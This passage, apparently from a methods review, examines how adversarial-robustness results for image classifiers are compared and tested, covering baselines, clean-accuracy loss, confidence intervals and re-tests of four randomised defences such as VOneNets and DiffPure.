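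Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would also recognise every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%. The judgements came from three people on the team, so they are weak evidence for an exact figure. Still, the gap between 73.7% and 100% overstates how much a better defence could gain.

### Matched comparisons and the best known model

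A matched comparison, in which the baseline and the new defence use the same network, data, compute and tuning effort, estimates how much the new idea adds. A comparison with the strongest known model shows whether a user should adopt the new defence today. A good result in one comparison is only weak evidence of a good result in the other.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) has a clear example of the first kind. It compares a new training loss with TRADES on the same WideResNet-28-10, without extra data and over three runs each. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the new loss scored 55.8% and TRADES 55.2%, which is reasonable evidence of a small gain from the loss. Other WideResNet-28-10 networks score up to 67.7% on RobustBench with the help of 20 million synthetic images. The result doesn't justify replacing them, because someone would first have to train a network with both the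 new loss and the synthetic images.

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) train one network for several perturbation sizes and give it the size as an extra input. They compare methods on the same network, a ResNet-18 in most tests, but the published baselines date from 2017 to 2021, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs against newer defences. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results under L-infinity attacks, with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The first row shows the results of using a separate network for each size.

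| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for each size | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 43.1% |
| NuAT (2021) | 80.2% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 69.1% | 46.2% |
| New method | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The useful comparison is with the first row, because using a separate network for each size also requires knowing the size in advance. The single network is about as accurate as the five separate ones, which supports the design. NuAT is more accurate at the two largest sizes, even though it isn't given the size.

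The baselines are also weak for 2026. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022 that reaches 52.5% at 8/255 without extra data, under the stronger AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained network scores only 43.1% under PGD. A likely reason is its weight decay of 0.00002, which is 25 times smaller than the best value that Pang and colleagues tested. The new method used the same weight decay, so a better value might improve it too, but it might also lose its lead at 8/255.

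The choice of dataset also matters. On Tiny ImageNet with the larger WideResNet-28-10, the new method scored 21.8% at 8/255, while the network trained for that perturbation size scored 39.6%. The claim that one network matches a set of specialised networks is therefore too broad.

Authors who lack the compute to train the largest networks can still learn a good deal from a matched ResNet-18 experiment. They should tune the baseline properly, include the best recent ResNet-18 defence, and report the score of the best defence of any size so that readers can see how the result compares.

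### The loss of clean accuracy

Comparing robust models only with each other doesn't show how much clean accuracy they have all lost. *VanillaBench* calculates this loss for 186 models from RobustBench by subtracting the accuracy of a standard model, one without adversarial training, from each robust model's clean accuracy. It uses several baselines because "a standard model" may mean the best one on record, a typical one or one with the same architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

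| Models | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or related architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best standard models score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Comparing against these scores suits a user who could deploy any model, but it exaggerates the effect of adversarial training because the best standard models also have better architectures and far more training data. To correct for the difference in data, *VanillaBench* leaves out models trained on extra images, but the best scores stay exactly the same. The top ImageNet model is CoCa, which was trained on billions of web images, so the filter seems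 not to have worked.

The averages also include many old models. On average, the ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to L-infinity attacks are only 5.9 points behind the best standard model.

Comparing models of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, though about half of these comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the source of the standard figure. For a WideResNet-28-10, *VanillaBench* uses 96.0%, while RobustBench's own standard network scores 94.8%, so Wang's robust version, at 92.4%, is either 3.6 or 2.4 points less accurate. Wang's network was also trained on 20 million synthetic images that neither standard network had, and a standard network trained with those images might be more accurate than either.

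Training the same network once normally and once for robustness avoids most of these problems. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet. With standard training, clean accuracy was 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists the robust versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8% clean accuracy, a loss of about eight to nine points, or roughly a tenth of the original.

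Including a standard model in a results table shows how much clean accuracy a defence loses. The standard model sometimes has the best result on corrupted images, as in the fog example. It also tests the attack, which is probably not working if the model keeps more than a few per cent accuracy at the usual perturbation size.

### Test images and random seeds

A difference between two models can come from the choice of test images or from chance events in training. The two need separate checks.

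Robust accuracy measured on a small sample can differ from the figure for a larger one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% under AutoAttack for the Swin-L by Liu, Dong and colleagues, measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. RobustBench lists 59.6% for the same model on 5,000 images. The 95% margin of error for 1,000 images is about three points either way, so the results are compatible. But comparing a new defence tested on RobustBench's images with the 62.3% baseline could hide a real gain of two points.

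Testing both models on the same images gives a much more precise comparison. Let b be the number of images that only model A gets right, c the number that only model B gets right, and n the total. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 10,000 images, and only A is right on 420 of them while only B is right on 300. A leads by 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.7 points. If the models had accuracies near 50% and were tested on separate samples of this size, the margin of error would be 1.4 points either way, and the same lead could be due to chance. The first calculation requires results for each image, which authors can easily publish.

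It does not measure variation between training runs, however. Training again with another random seed may change the accuracy by more than the claimed gain. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.23 points for TRADES and 0.06 for the new loss. The new loss led by 0.60 points, which is more than four standard errors, but with only three runs the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. RobustBench tests one trained network per entry, so its figures don't show how much accuracy varies between seeds, and a lead of a few tenths of a point there is weak evidence that a method is better.

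### A specimen results table

The table below shows how authors might report a new CIFAR-10 defence aimed mainly at L-infinity attacks. All the figures are invented. The first three rows use the same network, 20 million synthetic images and equal training compute, with five runs each. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over those runs. The last three rows are single published models that the authors downloaded and tested themselves.

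| Model | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | Union | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| Tuned adversarial training | 92.3 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.2 | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 64.0 ± 0.3 | 82.4 ± 0.3 |
| New defence | 91.6 ± 0.2 | 68.1 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.4 | 63.1 ± 0.3 | 82.5 ± 0.4 |
| Best L-infinity model | 93.5 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 84.0 |
| Best L2 model | 95.4 | 58.0 | 84.8 | 57.6 | 88.0 |
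| Best corruption model | 96.6 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 92.7 |

The effect of the new idea is the difference between the second and third rows. Under L-infinity attacks, the new defence gains 1.2 points, about nine times the standard error, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It loses 2.6 points under L2 attacks and 0.9 on the union, the share of images that withstand both attacks. There is no measurable difference on corrupted images. Reporting only the L-infinity column would hide the losses under L2 and on the union.

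Compared with the ordinary network in the first row, the new defence lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points and adversarial training lowers it by 4.2. The attacks work on the ordinary network, reducing its accuracy to zero, but the new defence still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

The best L-infinity model beats the new defence in every column, so a user who can run it should choose it. If that model is ten times as large and trained on 15 times as many images, its lead doesn't show that the new idea is useless. Researchers could add the new defence to that model's training recipe or, if this takes too much compute, repeat the comparison in the second and third rows at two or three smaller sizes. If the gain of 1.2 points shrinks as the network grows, it will probably disappear at the size of the best model.

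Below the table, authors should state the attacks, the number of test images, the compute for training and for each prediction, and how many settings they tried for each method. A fair summary of these results would be "raises L-infinity robust accuracy by 1.2 points over adversarial training on the same network, with a loss under L2" rather than "a new state of the art in robustness".

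## Four published defences and how their comparisons held up

Four defences published between 2020 and 2026 show how much a result depends on both the attack and the baseline. All four add fresh random noise at every prediction, so an attacker has to average gradients over many runs. Their designers compared all four with adversarially trained models rather than only with an undefended network.

### VOneNets

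A VOneNet is an image network that uses a model of V1, the first area of the visual cortex, in place of the usual first layers. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*) designed it after finding that, among 30 ImageNet networks, those whose internal values better predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons tended to be more accurate under weak attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

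The model of V1 has three stages:

1. *Filters.* A set of 512 filters responds to stripes of particular widths and angles. Their settings follow measurements from monkeys, and training doesn't change them.
2. *Cells.* Half the filters imitate "simple cells", which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine two filters so that the exact position of the stripes hardly matters.
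3. *Noise.* Each response receives random noise with a variance equal to the response itself, roughly as in real neurons.

The rest of the network is then trained on ImageNet as usual. Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 with three other ResNet-50 networks. The attack column gives average accuracy over six tests, with two perturbation sizes for each of L-infinity, L2 and L1, and the corruption column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C.

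| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Trained for corruptions | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

The VOneNet has the best mean, which Dapello and colleagues present as outperforming the leading defences, although each specialised defence scores higher on the type of test it was designed for. The VOneNet's mean is highest because it scores close to the adversarially trained network on attacks and slightly above the undefended network on corruptions. Despite that small overall gain on corruptions, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% on contrast, the two corruptions that adversarial training also handles badly.

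The baselines were good, but the attacks were very small. Their L-infinity limits were 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual 4/255. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The adversarially trained network lost only ten points of its clean accuracy under these attacks, while the VOneNet lost almost 21. The adversarially trained network's main disadvantage was that its training had already lowered its clean accuracy.

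At 4/255, the VOneNet's accuracy was close to chance in the team's own supplementary tests. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 29.8% at that size in Croce and Hein's experiments. If the combined score had included attacks only at this size, the VOneNet's mean would have been about 20% and the adversarially trained network's about 31%.

At the smaller perturbation sizes, the gain over an undefended network is probably real. One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, objected that the team had used only one attack, and not a particularly strong one. The team had averaged ten gradients at each of 64 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). They then tried up to 128 gradients per step and other step sizes, and the VOneNet still had 26% accuracy at 1/255, compared with about 1% for the ordinary network. The reviewer remained somewhat sceptical but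 supported acceptance.

The noise accounts for most of the resistance to attacks. A VOneNet trained without it lost 30.6 of the 34.7 points gained under attack, while its accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. Noise can protect a network just by confusing the attacker, so the team also tested a network trained with noise but attacked and evaluated without it. This network kept more than half of the gain, which suggests that training with noise changed what the later layers learned.

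In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the V1 model in front of a three-layer network and compared it with an adversarially trained network of similar size, using CIFAR-10 and the usual limit of 8/255. They also replaced the V1 filters with wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters at several scales, followed by plain Gaussian noise.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, averaged gradients | AutoAttack, version for random models |
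|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Wavelets and noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

On AutoAttack alone, the V1 model would rank slightly ahead of adversarial training. If we take the lower figure for each model, the V1 model scores 9.5%, no better than guessing, and adversarial training scores 26.2%. The wavelet network leads adversarial training by almost 14 points before the same rule is applied and is just behind it afterwards. Its clean accuracy is also 12 points lower than that of adversarial training.

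*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) suggests that AutoAttack does poorly on random models because its attacks usually stop at the first wrong label to save time. A random model may give that label by chance and label the same image correctly on the next run. A better attack keeps going until the model mislabels the image on most runs. The version of AutoAttack for random models also drops Square Attack and FAB, leaving only two gradient attacks.

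Su and Kempe used a different dataset and a far smaller network, so their test does not directly refute the ImageNet results. But it leaves no reason to expect that the V1 model could replace adversarial training at the usual perturbation sizes. The adversarially trained baseline was also weak by 2023 standards, so narrowly beating it would not have made the wavelet network a leading defence.

The biological explanation has mixed support. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that replacing the measured filter settings with uniformly drawn ones reduced robustness to corruptions on Tiny ImageNet by a relative 8.7%. But *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that a VOneNet version of AlexNet was about as robust to attacks as an AlexNet that blurs its internal signals before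 shrinking them. Both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, so a comparison with the standard AlexNet alone could have made the V1 model seem necessary for the gain.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the possibly attacked image x:

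$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;z$$

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's change.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise in this way never increases the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images. They also bound how far the cleaned image can be from the original, and the bound grows with the noise. The best amount of noise is therefore enough to remove the attack without destroying the image's content. The first result covers only whole distributions, so an attacker who knows the diffusion model may still find a change to a particular image that survives the cleaning.

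The DiffPure team chose its baselines very well. It took adversarially trained models from RobustBench, matched the network architecture and tested against both L-infinity and L2 attacks. The table compares DiffPure with the best of these models trained without extra real images.

| Test | Network | Adversarial training | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 65.2% | 70.6% |
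| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | DeiT-S, a small vision transformer | 35.5% | 43.2% |

These are AutoAttack results on 512 images. The smaller L2 difference on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to little more than one image, so the claim of an advance depended on the L-infinity results. DiffPure also scored 55.0% against an attack that moves pixels, just above the 53.9% of a network trained specifically for that attack. Nie and colleagues did not test DiffPure on the standard corruption benchmarks, and they acknowledge that it cannot handle colour corruptions.

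The main weakness was in the gradients. Computing an exact gradient through all the cleaning steps normally requires storing every intermediate result. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on how accurately the computer solves that equation.

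Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly instead, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and averaged it over repeated runs. Their PGD attack left DiffPure with 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27.5 points less than the reported result with the adjoint method. It also succeeded more often than AutoAttack. Two other teams reached similar figures:

| Re-test, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Original figure | New figure |
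|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | 71.3% | 45.8% |

Three separately developed attacks agreed, so it is unlikely that any one of them merely exploited a quirk in the implementation. DiffPure went from leading the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 by more than five points to trailing it by about 18. *DiffAttack* also found much lower accuracy under L2, where DiffPure had only tied with its baselines.

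In the original paper, Nie and colleagues removed the noise from the second stage, so that the cleaning followed a fixed path. Accuracy on clean images rose by almost two points, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but the same drop would be expected if their attack could not handle randomness, so the result could have raised suspicion. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that Nie and colleagues had even found cases in which AutoAttack's version for random models did less damage than the standard version.

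The 46% figure may not be final either. Kassis and colleagues (2025), whose work Talluri summarises, criticise earlier tests for cleaning each attacked image only once. If the classifier labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of runs, the image will usually pass such a test. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong label (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

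A defender can respond by cleaning the image many times and taking the most common label, which in this example would almost always be right. Kassis and colleagues found that, with correct gradients, diffusion purification collapses even with voting. Their attack must therefore have made many images fail on most runs, a stronger result than finding an occasional failed run. Talluri adds that a separate project, DiffHammer, confirmed the findings.

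Purification still has the advantage that it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. Under the single-run tests, it gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier about the same robust accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' network, although each prediction took much longer. The evidence no longer supports the claim that purification beats leading adversarially trained models. The team had chosen strong baselines and used AutoAttack on both kinds of defence, but the comparison was unfair because the attack worked well only against the adversarially trained models.

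### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make an image classifier robust by combining many views of the same image. Their network receives copies at several resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack on the final prediction often leaves some of the earlier layers' predictions intact.

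A voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions in three steps:

1. From each classifier's scores, subtract that classifier's highest score.
2. From the scores for each class, subtract the highest score that any classifier now gives it.
3. For each class, take a middle value, such as the median, over the classifiers.

The purpose is to stop one overconfident classifier from deciding the label.

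In the headline results, for L-infinity attacks at 8/255, a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. This was comparable to the three leading models on CIFAR-10 and about five points above the best on CIFAR-100. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records on both datasets.

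Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued for their defence by noting that attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target class, whereas attacks on most ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise to people. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce changes that resemble the target class too, so this seemed to be independent evidence of robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the version without adversarial training. They found that the randomness and the voting rule both masked the gradients. With standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to below 15% on the CIFAR-10 model they tested. Networks from the first years of adversarial training have much higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

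Comparing the defence with the best models made the error more serious, because its 72% accuracy seemed to match the results of years of adversarial training without using any. Compared with an undefended network, the same accuracy would have looked like one more promising result. The recognisable changes were also poor evidence. They show that the gradients contain some meaningful information about the classes, but not that following those gradients leads to the most harmful change.

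### Noise and bilateral filters

The most recent of the four defences tries to improve an adversarially trained network. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to every input value and then smooth the image repeatedly. They add the noise in training as well as at every prediction, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than five times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

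A bilateral filter replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q}I(q)\;G_s(\|p-q\|)\;G_r(|I(p)-I(q)|)$$

I(q) is the value of pixel q, and W makes the weights add up to one. The weight G_s is large for pixels close to p, and G_r is large for pixels similar in colour to p. The filter therefore smooths an even patch of sky but leaves the edge between the sky and a roof fairly sharp. The largest network uses 20 rounds of filtering during training and 100 when making predictions.

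Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop different attacks. Adding random noise will probably move an attacked image away from the harmful images if those form thin threads in the space of all images, but it may not if they form a large ball. A filter that pulls every image back towards its original works best when the harmful images are far from that original. Combining noise with a filter might therefore help, but the argument assumes an ideal filter, so it doesn't establish how much the combination helps in practice.

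Their first experiment used a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Under PGD with averaged gradients, the accuracies were:

| Undefended | Filter | Noise | Noise, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 18.9% |

The combination gained 18.7 points, more than the 12.8-point sum of the separate gains, an effect Stalder and colleagues call supralinear. This is hard to interpret because accuracy started near zero. If an attack is far stronger than the network can withstand, one modest improvement may help it classify almost no additional images correctly, while two together help with many, even if they don't interact in any special way. On ten ImageNet classes, where the undefended network started at 11.5%, noise alone reached 36.1% and the combination reached 37.1%.

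This experiment also included a better baseline, a fast form of adversarial training, which reached 40.3% under the same attack. The strongest version of the filter reached 30.8%, so the defence does not replace adversarial training. The next table shows what it adds to adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column uses the version of AutoAttack for randomised models.

| Network and synthetic images | Without defence | With defence, standard AutoAttack | With defence, averaged gradients |
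|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, 1 million | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12, 50 million with defence | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The figure of 71.4% comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that network on 150 million images.

The paper ranks its largest network second on AutoAttack and third overall, which agrees with the RobustBench figures from April 2026. The network's standard AutoAttack result of 74.3% would place it between MeanSparse at 75.3% and Bartoldson's leading network at 73.7%. By lowest known accuracy, its 73.0% would place it just behind both MeanSparse at 73.1% and Bartoldson's network at 73.7%. But this is the paper's own placing and not an entry in the ranking, which doesn't accept random defences. The 0.6-point gain over Bartoldson's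 network also disappears with averaged gradients, which put the new network 0.7 points behind.

The claim about training compute also needs correcting. The new network used about 35% of the leader's compute, but so did the WideResNet-82-12 without the defence, which has the same size and trained for the same number of passes. The saving came from using a smaller network and training it for less time. The defence added 1.6 points of robust accuracy at roughly equal compute and with a third of the synthetic images, but clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower (90.1% against 93.0%).

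The paper also estimates that its networks need 15% to 50% as much compute as earlier ones to reach the same robust accuracy. That estimate relies on standard AutoAttack, which overstates the robust accuracy of a randomised defence. For the WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images, averaging gradients in the attack lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 points. On the paper's trend line for earlier models, a gain of that size takes about 1.7 times as much compute, so the weaker attack may account for much of this network's apparent saving.

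For the same network, the choice of baseline matters as much as the attack. The defence appears to add 6.5 points even with averaged gradients (from 64.4% to 70.9%). But Stalder and colleagues report that their retrained networks scored somewhat below published results, for reasons they could not identify. The best published WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench reaches 67.7% with 20 million synthetic images, and the gain over that network is 3.2 points, about half as large. A stronger attack would not have corrected this, because the problem is the low score of the network without the defence.

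How much to trust the remaining gain depends on how well the attacks handled the noise. Besides the two versions of AutoAttack, the team used a PGD attack that averaged only two gradients per step, compared with ten in the VOneNet tests. They also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone. They describe the filtered image without noise as the defence's true average output, but it is only an approximation. Because a bilateral filter is nonlinear, the average of many filtered noisy images generally differs from the filtered clean image.

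The defence improved accuracy under all of these attacks. The paper reports a gain of at least 5.5 percentage points, but that figure covers only the two smaller designs and excludes AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack with averaged gradients, the smallest network gained only 4.1 points. The especially large gains at bigger perturbation sizes did not appear under the attack designed for this defence, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that those gains came partly from gradient masking in the filter. They believe a substantial part of the improvement at 8/255 is real.

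Results from similar defences give reason for caution. Versions of AutoAttack adapted to random models overstated the accuracy of the V1 model by 18 points and that of DiffPure by about 24. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that lost only a few per cent of their accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, but an attack that bypassed the gradient masking succeeded almost every time. Adversarial training of the underlying classifier made the gradient attacks even less effective, so a defence that combines a front end with adversarial training may be especially hard to test. For the largest network here, an overestimate of 1.6 points would account for the whole gain.

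But random processing can also help. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* tested random image transformations with an attack much stronger than AutoAttack. The transformations gave no real robustness on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but they gave substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training increased it further. The new defence could turn out the same way.

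The paper has less evidence on other kinds of change. The defence improved accuracy under L2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on, but the team did not use the standard corruption benchmarks. The defence also raised the small networks' accuracy in Gaussian noise from 31.9% to 59.6%, but the test noise had a variance of 0.03, close to the 0.032 used in training, so this was hardly a distribution shift.

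No one seems to have published an independent re-test of the defence by December 2026. The code is public, so another team could compute exact gradients through all the filters, average them over many more noise samples, and check each attacked image on repeated runs. It should also retrain the largest network without the defence on the same 50 million images, because without that comparison even a perfect attack could not distinguish the effect of the filter from that of differences in training.
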